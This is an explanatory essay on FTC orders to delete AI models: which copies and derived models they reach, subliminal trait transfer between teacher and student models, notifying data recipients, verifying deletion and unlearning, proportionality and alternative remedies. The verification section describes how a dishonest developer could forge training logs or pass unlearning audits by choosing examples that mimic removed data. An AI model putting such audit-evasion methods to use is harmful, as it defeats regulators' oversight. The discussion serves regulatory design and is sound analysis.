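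## How far does a deletion order reach, and how can compliance be checked?

A deletion order can require a company to destroy every copy of a model that it controls and, if worded broadly, most models built from that one. The order has little force against outsiders who already hold copies, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. To check compliance, an inspector can confirm that a particular file is gone, but no test can prove that no copy survives elsewhere, so regulators have relied mainly on sworn statements.

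### Following one model through its copies

Suppose the employer in our example copied 20,000 of its job applications from a job board without permission, and the FTC orders it to destroy any model "developed in whole or in part using" those applications. The employer has already supplied its hiring model to other companies.

The order clearly covers the final weights and their backups. It also covers checkpoints, but only those the employer saved after it began training on the job board's applications. If the employer used those applications only in a last round of fine-tuning, it may keep the checkpoints from before that round.

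Backups can be hard to find. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Copies can build up in cloud storage, on test servers and on engineers' laptops.

Under the order against the telehealth company Cerebral, set out in the FTC's *Joint Stipulation for Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2024), information counts as deleted if Cerebral doesn't keep it in a form that anyone could retrieve and if nobody can retrieve it "in the normal course of business". A backup tape in a warehouse seems to fail the first requirement because somebody could restore it, but a company might argue that nobody does so in the normal course of business. The definition mentions only personal information, and although the order also tells Cerebral to delete certain models, it doesn't explain what deleting a model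 means.

A customer that trains the hiring model further starts from weights that the job board's data helped to set, so the FTC's wording also covers the new version. What the customer holds depends on how it trained the model. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, to add to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million in total, a small adapter might have 65,536 numbers. If customers have only adapters and the employer hosts the original weights, destroying those weights disables every customer's version. A customer that has downloaded the weights can keep using its version.

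Developers also merge models by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.12 in the hiring model and 0.08 in another company's model, it is 0.10 in an equal merger of the two. The words "in part" would cover this merger, and even a merger of ten models if only one had used the job board's data.

The wording is least clear when a model, called the student, learned from the outputs of another, called the teacher. Suppose the employer has its hiring model score a million invented applicants, then trains a student on the scores. The employer could argue that it developed the student using scores, not the job board's applications. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would let any company copy its model this way before deleting it.

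The argument is weaker under other orders. The FTC's order against Rite Aid covers data, models and algorithms "derived in whole or in part" from the disputed pictures, and a model's scores can be derived data. The order against Cerebral also covers predictions, as well as products that such data have "improved or enhanced".

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire its teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect called "subliminal learning". This undermines a defence that a company might offer, that a student is clean because its training data had nothing to do with the disputed subject.

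Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When asked for their favourite animal, students often answered "cat".

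The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with the cat instruction generated a million number sequences. After training on them, a student that started as the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in only a few per cent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

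A toy example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its output on number tasks is 2a + b, and its tendency to answer "cat" is a. At first a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, so the number output is 0.4. A developer creates a teacher by raising a to 0.2, which raises the number output to 0.6. The student starts from the original weights and trains until its number output is also 0.6. Training moves a twice as far as b, because a counts double in that output, so the student ends with a at 0.18 and b at 0.24. It now has most of the teacher's tendency to answer "cat", though it trained only on number tasks.

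A second student starts with a at 0.1 and b at 0.5. It is just as likely to answer "cat" as the first student was, but its number output is 0.7, which is too high. Training therefore lowers both weights, and a ends at 0.06, further from the teacher's value than it started.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for models that share a starting point, and found no transfer between models that started separately. Several later experiments had similar results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. For instance, a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher named cats in 1.2 per cent of answers, compared with 2.0 per cent before training.

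A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher's preference even when the two did not start as the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models and counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's favourite animal more than any control student did. This happened in 97 per cent of runs when teacher and student began as the same model, and in 19 per cent when they had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order. Among these successful runs, the typical gain was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 points for the different ones.

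Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student model's weights instead of an adapter. It also usually faded when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

The trait can also be a useful skill, which matters more than a favourite animal to a regulator trying to stop a company from keeping what it gained. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words, then trained students on its answers to general instructions. In the stronger of two versions, a student with the same base model as the teacher gained 32.5 percentage points at letter counting, reaching 59.8 per cent, but a student from another model family gained nothing.

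These experiments show that a company cannot prove a student model is clean by searching its training text for forbidden subjects, though they do not show that personal records pass from teacher to student. An order should therefore define derivative models by which weights they started from and which models' outputs they trained on. The risk of hidden transfer is greatest when the student and teacher share a base model, which is common because many developers adapt the same few public models. A student with a different base model can still learn a great deal from the visible content of a teacher's answers, so an order against unlawful gains should cover it too.

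### Telling other companies to delete

The FTC has tried to reach copies held outside a company by requiring the company to pass on the deletion demand. The Rite Aid, Avast and Cerebral orders all do this, though their terms differ.

| Order | What the company must tell recipients to delete | What the company must send the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Shoppers' photos and videos, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them | Its instructions, and any replies within ten days of receiving them |
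| Avast | Browsing records, models or algorithms derived from them, and software for analysing them | A sworn statement that it issued the instructions, and all the correspondence |
| Cerebral | Patients' information, with an exception for continuing care | A list of recipients and what each received, its instructions, and any replies within five days |

Cerebral must delete some of its own models, but its deletion instruction to recipients of patients' details covers only the information. A recipient that had trained a model on those details could follow the instruction and keep the model.

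Data can spread widely before a deletion order takes effect. The FTC alleged that Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot had sold browsing records to more than 100 third parties. The settlement took effect in June 2024, so the buyers had at least four years to build things with the records. In AVG's *Information Regarding Avast's Settlement with the FTC*, a notice to customers, Avast promised to delete the browsing information in Jumpshot's databases, but it had no such control over the buyers' databases.

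These clauses set no penalty for a recipient that refuses. The defendant complies by sending the instruction, requesting confirmation where the order requires it, and forwarding the reply. The recipient was not a party to the case, and an American injunction generally binds outsiders only if they know about it and act together with the defendant. Rite Aid's deletion clause uses the same standard. A vendor that hid a copy for Rite Aid would probably be bound, but a buyer that simply kept what it had bought years earlier probably would not.

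The FTC would then have to bring a separate case and show that the recipient had itself broken the law. The forwarded letters would help, because they identify who has the material and prove that the recipient knew about the allegations.

Cerebral's order also puts some commercial pressure on third parties by barring Cerebral from sending any of them more personal information until that party confirms in writing that it received the deletion instruction. But the third party doesn't have to confirm that it deleted anything, and the restriction matters little to a company that no longer wants Cerebral's data. A supplier has more power if its contracts already require customers to delete a model on request and let it check that they have.

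### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it may not know who has them. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) describes powerful models that people can run on a personal computer or phone. Their requests don't go to the developer, so it cannot see how they use the model or switch it off.

In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its page on Hugging Face. Other users posted what they described as a mirror of the deleted page on the same site, so people could still download the model. Runway was not under a deletion order, but an order against it alone would have left the same copies in circulation.

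Withdrawn datasets also continue to circulate. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photos of some 100,000 people, which researchers used to train face recognition systems. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found that copies and derived datasets were still available and that researchers were still publishing work based on them.

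Perez makes a similar point about stopping AI systems in general: "a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere".

An order can still make a published model harder to find. The developer can ask hosting sites to remove it and give them the file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that they can search for exact copies. But changing one weight, or storing the weights with fewer decimal places, produces a different hash. Established companies may also stop using a model once they know it is under an order, though someone who wants to misuse it has little reason to stop.

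### Sworn statements, records and inspections

Rite Aid and Avast had to swear under penalty of perjury that they had deleted the required material. The threat of prosecution discourages lying, but a manager who doesn't know about a copy on an engineer's laptop can honestly swear that the deletion was complete. Outsiders may learn even less, as with Clarifai's certification to the FTC.

The FTC's *Decision* in Avast's case and its order against Cerebral both require a stronger check on the company's privacy programme than on deletion. An independent assessor must review the programme every two years for 20 years, and may not rely primarily on management's word. These reviews cover how the company handles data from then on. The deletion clauses are in other parts of the orders, which the assessor is not required to review. The FTC could close this gap by having the same assessor check the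 deletion.

An assessor would need records of where the company's data came from. In CyberScoop's *The FTC’s biggest AI enforcement tool?*, Ben Winters of the privacy group EPIC argued that the threat of deletion encourages companies to keep such records. A company that can't show which models used the disputed data may have to delete an "overinclusive set" of them. Good records would link each dataset to the training runs that used it, each run to the weights it produced, and each set of weights to everyone who received a copy.

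Inspectors could check these records against other evidence. They could search the company's storage for files with known hashes and read access logs to see who had copied the weights. If the company claimed to have retrained its model, its computing bills should show that it used enough processing power to do so. These checks work best if the company has to preserve the evidence from the start of an investigation.

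If a company encrypts its model's weights, it can destroy the key instead of tracking down every backup, because the encrypted copies can't be read without it. But running a model normally requires decrypting the weights, so an inspector would still have to consider whether somebody saved an unencrypted copy.

### Why the weights cannot prove that data is gone

An inspector may also have to check a company's claim that it removed the unlawful data from a model it kept. The hiring formula shows that inspecting the weights is not enough.

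Suppose the formula is score = w × (years of experience), and w is 0.2. An applicant with two years' experience scores 0.4. If the recruiter invited that person, the score should have been 1, so it is 0.6 too low, and a training step of 0.01 raises w by 0.01 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.012. An invited applicant with three years' experience scores 0.6, which is 0.4 too low, and raises w by 0.01 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.012. Either application produces a weight of 0.212. If the employer trained on the first, it could claim to have used the second, and nobody could disprove the claim from the weight.

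In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks. They looked for batches of permitted data that would change the weights in almost the same way as batches containing the data to be removed. A company could use these batches to write a false training log for a model it had never changed. They concluded that an auditor has to check the procedure a company followed, because no one can prove from the weights that unlearning took place.

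Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that an almost identical update is not good enough. They gave conditions under which no other batch could produce exactly the same weights, and the conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled. They also found that small differences grew as training went on. An inspector who repeats the training and insists on an exact match could catch many false logs, but only if the company kept detailed records and can reproduce its calculations exactly. Abdullah's replay method does this, but it has been shown only on one processor at a time.

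Inspectors can also test how a model behaves. Suppose the job board had planted 100 fake applications that listed a nonexistent certificate, and marked them all as successful. If the employer's model gives extra points for that certificate, it very probably learned from the job board's data. A model that gives no extra points could still have learned from that data, because the employer might have found the fake certificate and trained the model to ignore it while keeping everything else it learned from the job board.

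Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (2024) that a dishonest developer can pass both tests that use planted data and checks that repeat its claimed retraining. In one attack, the developer retrains only on permitted data, but at each step it picks the examples whose effect on the weights is closest to that of the data it was supposed to remove. The log is accurate, but the forbidden data still guided the training. An inspector could make this harder by choosing the random order of the examples, so that the developer cannot select them.

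### How often should a regulator test?

If a test can give only a probable answer, a regulator has to decide how many to run. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game between a company and an auditor. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, knowing that better unlearning makes its model less accurate. The auditor chooses how many tests to pay for. If the model fails any test, the company pays a fine and has to do the unlearning properly.

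They measure thoroughness by ε, as in certified removal, where a smaller value means more thorough unlearning. They put the damage to the model at

G × (share of data removed)² / ε

where G depends on the model. Halving ε doubles the damage, and doubling the share of data to be removed quadruples it.

The definition of ε also limits what a test can detect. Suppose a test wrongly fails 1 per cent of honestly retrained models. It can then fail at most e^ε per cent of models unlearned to level ε (ignoring a small extra allowance in the definition). That is about 1.6 per cent if ε is 0.5, and 20 per cent if ε is 3. Running ten independent tests would raise the 20 per cent to 89 per cent, but would also wrongly fail about 10 per cent of honestly retrained models. A rule that punishes a company for failing any single test therefore needs tests with very low false alarm rates.

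Lin and colleagues find that an auditor can reasonably run fewer tests as deletion requests increase. More requests make thorough unlearning more burdensome, so companies do it less well, which makes them easier to catch. They also favour announcing the number of tests in advance, because a company that knows it will face serious scrutiny has reason to comply. In simulations based on real data, disclosure increased the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 per cent and the company's by up to 75 per cent, compared with an existing approach.

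The case for announcing inspections is plausible, but the percentages are a poor guide to what a real regulator would gain, since they depend on the values the simulation gives to fines, accuracy and the cost of testing. The damage formula comes from theory for models with a bowl-shaped error surface, which large neural networks don't have. The tests must also be independent, but ten similar tests of one model may all miss the same thing. Above all, the game covers a company that unlearns carelessly, but not one that shows the auditor a properly retrained model and keeps the old one on another server.

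### A deleted file and a surviving copy

An inspector can verify that a known copy of a model has been deleted by finding the file, watching an engineer erase it and confirming that nobody can recover it from that disk. But to prove that no copy remains, the inspector would have to check every place where one might be, including places the company has forgotten or is hiding.

Even an honest company can easily miss one. Suppose it has 40 copies of a model, and its search has a 2 per cent chance of overlooking each. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one copy survives is

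1 − 0.98⁴⁰

or about 55 per cent. A second search by somebody else would help, provided that it did not start from the same incomplete list.

A regulator can reduce this problem by making the duty permanent. If an order requires only deletion within 45 days, a company that finds an old backup three years later may claim it has already complied. An order that also forbids the company to keep, use or share the model would clearly cover that backup. It would also give former employees a definite violation to report and the regulator a reason to test later products for signs that they came from the banned model.

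### What a checkable order should specify

- Which models the company must delete, with the hash of each known file, and which dates and training data bring other models within the order.
- Whether the order covers checkpoints, adapters, fine-tuned versions, mergers and students, and whether it still applies after several generations of copying.
- What deletion means for weights, including backups and encrypted copies, and the deadline for each.
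- Whether the company must also delete the training data, and which logs it must keep so that an inspector can trace the data's use without keeping the data itself.
- Who received the weights, the data or the outputs, what the company must tell them, and what it must do if they refuse, such as ending their licence and reporting them.
- Who must swear to the deletion, where they searched and what they know first-hand.
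- Who may inspect the company's storage, logs and computing bills, and for how long.
- If the company may keep an altered model, which tests it must pass, who chooses the test data, and how often the tests may wrongly fail an honestly retrained model.
- Who may keep a sealed copy or other evidence, on what legal ground, and when they must destroy it.
- What the company must publish about the models it deleted and the copies it could not reach.

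## When is deletion out of proportion to the wrong?

Even a clear, easily checked deletion order can destroy far more value than the company gained by breaking the law. The FTC's usual wording doesn't prevent this, because it covers any model trained even partly on the disputed data. So far the models have been small and specialised, and the orders have probably been fair. But the same wording could cost the owner of a large language model hundreds of millions of dollars over a trivial amount of text. Deletion is easiest to justify when the company knowingly broke the law and either the data supplied most of the model's value or the model is cheap to replace.

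### The "no bad bytes" rule

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawfully used blog post of 500 words would be enough to require deleting a model trained on trillions of words. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, and Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million, or 0.000009 per cent of that. If training on Shakespeare turned out to be unlawful, the FTC's wording would cover all of GPT-4, including its ability to write software and translate languages, which owes almost nothing to Shakespeare.

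Wilf-Townsend accepts that the early orders were reasonable, including the one against Cambridge Analytica, whose formula depended on the Facebook data. Everalbum mixed its customers' photos with public datasets that its competitors could also use, so most of the model's commercial value probably came from the photos.

A disproportionate outcome is more likely when private plaintiffs can ask for deletion. A regulator can decide not to seek an excessive remedy, but a plaintiff has a strong incentive to threaten one. Suppose a blogger has lost $1,000 and the model would cost $100 million to replace. If the model's owner sees a 5 per cent chance that a judge will order deletion, it could rationally pay up to $5 million to settle. The settlement would then depend almost entirely on the cost of replacing the model rather than on the blogger's loss.

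The *New York Times* case against OpenAI is harder to classify. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) called deletion likely to be disproportionate in that case. The 2025 article is more guarded and says deletion might be justified if huge portions of a model's training data infringed copyright.

### Wilf-Townsend's test

Under Wilf-Townsend's proposed test, a judge or regulator first estimates roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the judge or regulator then considers how culpable the company was, how much hardship each side would suffer, and whether a milder order would work.

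A company that ignores the law is more culpable than one that makes an honest mistake. In the Alexa case, the FTC alleged that Amazon discovered several times over the years that it was not deleting location data as customers had asked, and failed to fix the problem each time. A developer that buys a dataset the seller has vouched for is much less culpable, especially since nobody can check the origin of every item in a dataset of trillions of tokens.

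For the balance of hardships, Wilf-Townsend draws on disputes over buildings that stick out onto a neighbour's land. American courts normally order the owner to remove the intruding part. But if the intrusion is small, the builder didn't know about the intrusion and removal would be very expensive, they usually let the building stay and make the builder pay for the strip of land. Similarly, someone who mistakenly takes another person's timber and makes something from it can often keep the product and pay for the timber.

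The comparison with a wall built a few inches over a boundary is weaker when the model is still doing harm. The wall does the neighbour little further damage, but a model that recites people's addresses could hurt someone new every day. The judge also has to consider the public, including businesses that rely on the model and patients who benefit from it. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), a paper on chatbots' false claims about people, would add the environmental impact of retraining.

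Wilf-Townsend thinks regulators should take particular care with deletion orders, because they can't easily undo an excessive one by bargaining. A private plaintiff who wins a deletion order can agree not to enforce it in return for payment, so a valuable model may survive. If the FTC did the same, it would be selling a company permission to keep benefiting from a violation, and it wouldn't know what price the victims would accept.

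### Two invented cases

These two companies are invented, as are all the figures.

| | Face-recognition model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data taken unlawfully | 400,000 of 1 million photos (40%) | 10 billion of 10 trillion tokens (0.1%) |
| What the company knew | It had promised users not to train on their photos | Its supplier had assured it that the text was lawful |
| Cost of retraining | $50,000 | $100 million |
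| Who depends on the model | A few dozen shops | Thousands of businesses |
| Continuing harm | The company profits from photos people never agreed to share for this purpose | The model occasionally repeats a passage, and a filter catches most of these |

The percentages seem to settle both cases, but they are a poor guide to how much the data contributed.

Extra data usually helps less as a dataset grows. Suppose the face-recognition model's error rate falls with the square root of the number of photos, and is 2 per cent with all million. With only the 600,000 lawful photos, it would be

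2% × √(1,000,000 / 600,000) = 2.6%

So the unlawful 40 per cent of the photos reduced the error rate by only 0.6 percentage points. But if they were the only photos taken in bad light, and the shops' cameras mostly record in bad light, the model might be nearly useless without them.

A small share of the data can also be a large amount. At about 75 words per 100 tokens, 10 billion tokens would fill 75,000 books of 100,000 words each. If the books were medical textbooks and the model's main customers were hospitals, that 0.1 per cent might account for much of its revenue. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) gives a real example, the legal assistant CoCounsel. Its owner, Thomson Reuters, says it is based on GPT-4 and fine-tuned with more than 30,000 legal questions. Those questions must be a tiny fraction of the data behind the product, but lawyers probably pay for it largely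 because of them.

### Comparing the model with one trained without the data

The most direct way to measure the data's contribution is to train a second model the same way but without the disputed data, then test both on the tasks customers need done. The face-recognition company could do this several times, at $50,000 a run, to average out chance differences. If the error rate rose from 2 to 2.6 per cent without the data, the judge could ask what customers would have paid for the less accurate model.

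Comparing a model's value with and without certain data can understate the value of data that overlap. Suppose a developer unlawfully copies two news archives that cover the same events. Either archive alone would add $10 million to the model's value, and both together add the same amount. Removing just one leaves the model's value unchanged, so each publisher appears to have contributed nothing, although together they contributed $10 million.

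A method called the Shapley value corrects for this by averaging an archive's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added the data. Each archive adds $10 million if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each contributes $5 million on average. Large models have far too many sources for anyone to try every order, so researchers have to estimate these values.

The comparison also leaves out money the developer saved. If the face-recognition company had bought 400,000 similar photos, its model would work just as well, but the company would have had to pay for them. The price it avoided is a better measure of its gain here.

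Training a second language model without the text, for a full comparison, would cost another $100 million. Once it was trained, the developer would have a lawful replacement and little reason to keep the old model. A judge would more likely have to rely on experiments with much smaller models, which may not show how the text affects a large one.

Margot Kaminski, in Jotwell, objects that trying to value the data could undo one of deletion's main benefits. Regulators turned to deletion partly because courts struggle to put a price on a loss of privacy. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, they would have to put a price on the data, which is also hard to measure, and large companies would pay experts to dispute every figure.

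Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue in *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (2024) that courts can measure a social-media company's gains much more easily than the harm its recommendations do to any one person. That may be right about total gains, since advertising revenue appears in the company's accounts. But no company's accounts show how much of a model's value came from one batch of training data.

Kaminski's objection is strongest in the middle of the range, for instance when a company has fine-tuned a general model on unlawful data. At the extremes, Wilf-Townsend is right that a rough answer will do, since one novel clearly contributes very little to GPT-4. For the cases in between, a judge could put the risk of uncertainty on the company, as American courts generally do when they calculate a wrongdoer's profits. The company has the data and the training program, so it is best placed to run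 the comparison. If it doesn't run it, the judge could assume that the data mattered.

### What the test would decide

The face-recognition company should have to delete its model. If the comparison shows a small difference in accuracy, the value of the data doesn't settle the matter, but the other factors are enough to justify deletion. The company broke a promise to its users, and it can replace the model for $50,000. No other remedy would be much cheaper, and filtering the model's outputs would not stop the company from profiting from the photos.

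Deleting the language model would be out of proportion. If the text was a mixture of ordinary web pages, the comparison would probably show no measurable difference. The developer acted in good faith, and deletion would cost it at least $100 million and disrupt thousands of customers. The writers would benefit more from payment and a better filter.

The answer would change if the same 0.1 per cent consisted of medical records and the model kept revealing patients' diagnoses despite the filters. Even if the records added almost nothing to the model's value, the patients' hardship could outweigh the developer's.

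Deciding cases one at a time creates another problem. If a developer took 0.1 per cent of a model's text from each of 1,000 publishers, a court would tell any publisher that sued alone that its contribution was too small to justify deletion, even though the developer had taken all of the text unlawfully. Wilf-Townsend suggests that class actions are the best way to combine such claims.

### The case for a severe penalty

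A company may break the law because it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose a licence for some text costs $10 million and regulators catch one violation in four. The average cost of taking the text without permission is then

¼ × penalty

If a licence costs $10 million and only one violator in four is penalised, the penalty must be $40 million for the average cost of a violation to equal the price of the licence. If the penalty is $20 million, the average cost is $5 million, and a company that thinks only about money will take the text without a licence. A penalty equal to the licence fee would deter even less, because the average cost would be $2.5 million.

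Wilf-Townsend accepts this reason for raising penalties but points out that the calculation still has to start from the size of the wrong. The cost of deletion depends mainly on the cost of the model, so it matches the right penalty only by chance. If regulators catch one violation in four, the average cost of losing the invented $100 million language model is $25 million per violation, two and a half times the $10 million price of the licence. The average cost would equal that price if regulators caught only one violation in ten.

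Deletion can also be too weak. Suppose the face-recognition company could have licensed the 400,000 photos for $1 each but used them without permission. If the FTC catches it, the company has to spend $50,000 on retraining and $400,000 on licensing the photos. If the chance of being caught is one in four, cheating costs an average of $112,500, much less than the $400,000 for licensing the photos from the start. An order against this company should include a fine as well.

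The case for deleting a model is strongest when the alternative is to delete only the source files. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* that deleting only the files lets a developer turn a violation into a permanent asset. The developer has avoided paying to license the data and reached the market sooner, and the model keeps what it learned. If companies can expect to keep most of the benefit, they have little reason to ask permission, which economists call moral hazard.

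That is a good argument against deleting only the files, but it doesn't show that a court must order the model deleted. A large enough payment can also make the violation unprofitable. Anthropic kept its models, but its settlement over pirated books came to about $3,000 per book, many times what buying copies would have cost.

The cases that Utsunomiya and colleagues cite also suggest limits on deletion. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), a studio had plagiarised a play to make a film, but the Supreme Court upheld an award of only a fifth of the film's profits because the actors and the production accounted for much of its success. The group also relies on trade-secret cases in which courts removed a company's unfair head start. Such orders usually last only as long as the head start would have, which suggests keeping a model off the market for a time rather than destroying it.

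Wilf-Townsend argues that making a company pay instead of deleting its model may not stop the harm. If the company can keep using the model at no further cost, it will probably do so, even when the model reveals private information. Current damages are also rarely high enough to deter companies the way deletion would.

Harsh penalties work best on people who can choose to comply. A developer can't check every page in a dataset of trillions of tokens, so being careful won't remove the risk that one unlawful blog post could ruin it. It may decide not to build a useful model at all. But if only deliberate violations were punished, companies would avoid finding out where their data came from. A better rule would reserve the harshest orders for companies that knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the data were unlawful.

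### When the order hits someone else

Lee's objection that deletion may not affect the wrongdoer applies to unlawful data as well as harmful use. A data supplier might obtain photos unlawfully and lie about it to the developer that buys them. Deleting the model would then destroy the developer's investment but nothing the supplier owned. Under American restitution law, an innocent person who benefits from someone else's wrong normally owes much less than the wrongdoer.

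One reply is that developers who might lose a model because of a supplier's misconduct will check where the data came from and insist on a contract that makes the supplier pay for any loss. Such a contract would move some of the cost back to the wrongdoer, but it works poorly if the supplier has few assets, and even a careful buyer can't detect every lie. A judge could reasonably spare a developer that had made serious checks and treat one that had asked no questions more harshly.

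Deletion can also hurt innocent businesses that build on the model. In Lee's example, a résumé-screening tool that discriminates against women and a harmless email-summary tool are based on the same language model. Deleting the model because of the first tool would also disable the second.

The damage depends on how easily such businesses can switch. Lee points out that a company which has customised a general chatbot only through written instructions can probably move them to a rival's model without much trouble. One that has fine-tuned the model may have to repeat expensive training and testing. Even the owner of a widely used service may not know who depends on it. Some technology companies find out by running a "scream test", in which they briefly switch a component off and see who complains.

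A notice period would reduce this damage. An order could immediately stop the developer from signing up new customers, but give existing ones six months to test a replacement. The developer could publish the shutdown date, help customers move their fine-tuning data, and run short planned outages to find those who had missed the announcement. Where the law allows, the order could also require the developer to give up its profits from those months, so that it doesn't gain from the delay.

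Giving notice before deletion is more suitable when the complaint is about how the developer got its data than when the model is dangerous. Letting a model summarize emails lawfully for six more months would do little harm, but letting it leak medical records for that long could do a lot. A regulator might have to block the dangerous use at once and allow the others to continue for a while.

A developer can sometimes replace a faulty model so that its users still have one to use. Johnson and colleagues describe a program that the health-software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Several hundred US hospitals had deployed it when independent investigations revealed flaws. Epic released a second version that used completely different inputs and predicted a different target, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data.

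### Would a lawful version have existed anyway?

Lee also objects that deletion assumes the model would not exist without the unlawful data. That assumption is sometimes right, as it would be for CoCounsel if its legal questions had been stolen. But OpenAI would almost certainly have built GPT-4 without Shakespeare, and that version would have been worth nearly as much. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, deleting the whole model would take far more from OpenAI than it had gained from the wrong.

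Lee compares this with the rule that stops American prosecutors from using evidence the police found through an unlawful search. The police can't make the evidence admissible by saying they could have got a warrant, but it is admissible if they also obtained it by a separate, lawful route. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't escape deletion by saying it could have asked for permission. It has a better argument if it would have trained much the same model without the data.

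The developer should have to prove that it could have built the model without the disputed text. An earlier version trained without the text would be good evidence, as would records showing that the text was a minor late addition. A general assurance that other data were available would not be enough, because any wrongdoer could give one.

Even if the developer proves it, somebody may ask why it can't just build the lawful version now. For a small model, it often can. But retraining the hypothetical language model without the text would cost $100 million. Leaving the text out before training would have cost almost nothing, which makes the original violation less excusable but doesn't make retraining any cheaper.

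### Small firms and large ones

The same deletion order can ruin one company and barely affect another. Suppose two companies trained speech-recognition models on the same unlawful recordings, and each would need $2 million to retrain. One has twelve employees, a single product and no way to raise the money, so the order would put it out of business. The other earns more than $2 million a day and can train a replacement in three weeks. With a 90-day deadline, like Everalbum's, it would have the new model ready before it had to delete the old one, and its customers might notice nothing.

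Wilf-Townsend cites Tiffany Li's warning that model deletion could harm smaller companies and discourage innovation. Deleting a small firm's model could also strengthen the large companies whose conduct the remedy is meant to restrain, since they would pick up the firm's customers. Some of those customers might have no good substitute, for example if the firm's model was the only one that worked for people with a particular speech impairment.

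A judge weighing the balance of hardships could treat the two companies differently. If the small firm acted in good faith and most of its recordings were lawful, the judge could let it keep the model running while it earned the money to retrain. The large company should face a fine on top of deletion, because three weeks of retraining would hardly deter it. A company that replaces its models every few months also loses almost nothing by deleting one it was about to retire.

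But small size alone is a poor reason to spare a firm from deletion. If nearly all of the small firm's recordings were unlawful, then its business depended on the violation, and keeping it open would be unfair to competitors that paid for their recordings. A general exemption for small firms would also encourage large companies to leave the risky work of collecting data to small ones and then buy the results.

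## How does deletion compare with other remedies for defective AI?

Deletion is the surest way to stop a company from using a model again, but no court can undo it. If a lawfully built model turns out to be dangerous, taking it out of service and repairing it is usually quicker and wastes less. People the model has already harmed need money or a new decision on their case, and deletion gives them neither. Deletion makes most sense when the company should never have had the model, or when the theft of a copy would be disastrous.

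The table compares the main options. An order can combine several of them, and the speeds are only typical.

| Remedy | What it stops | Whom it compensates | Speed | Reversible? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Harm that informed users can avoid | Nobody | Hours or days | Yes | A credible risk |
| Repair | The known fault, if the repair works | Nobody | Days to months | Yes, if the old version survives | The fault, and tests of the repair |
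| Withdrawal | New supply, or all use of a model on the company's own servers | Nobody | Hours for such a model | Yes | A serious risk, sometimes on early evidence |
| Recall | Harm from copies customers already have | Customers, if it includes refunds | Hours for an online update, years for physical parts | Usually | A pattern of failure in foreseeable use |
| Ban on a use | One harmful use by one company | Nobody | At once, after an order | Yes | Harm from that use |
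| Head-start ban | All use, for as long as lawful development would have taken | Nobody directly | At once, after a ruling | It expires | A violation, and the time it saved |
| Continuing royalty | Nothing, but use costs more | Owners of the data | After a ruling, then regularly | A court can change the rate | A violation, and a fair price |
| Damages | Nothing directly | Injured people | Often years | Yes, by repayment | Injury, cause and amount |
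| Surrender of profits | Nothing directly | Victims or the state | Often years | Yes, by repayment | Profit from the wrong |
| Outside monitoring | Nothing alone, but it exposes breaches | Nobody | Months to set up | Yes | Reason to doubt the company's own reports |
| Sealed storage | All use, unless someone breaks the seal | Nobody | Days | Yes | Reason to stop use and to keep the model |
| Deletion | All use of the destroyed copies | Nobody | Days to months after an order | No | Unlawful data or grave harm, and why less would fail |

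### How a product recall works

In the United States, a car recall usually begins with complaints, crash reports or the maker's own tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate, and it can order a recall if the maker refuses one, though most makers agree. Once a maker concludes that its cars have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell the agency. It must then notify the owners, normally within 60 days, and either repair or replace the cars at no charge or refund their price less depreciation. It must also report how many cars it has fixed. If the fix doesn't seem to have worked, the agency can open a new inquiry.

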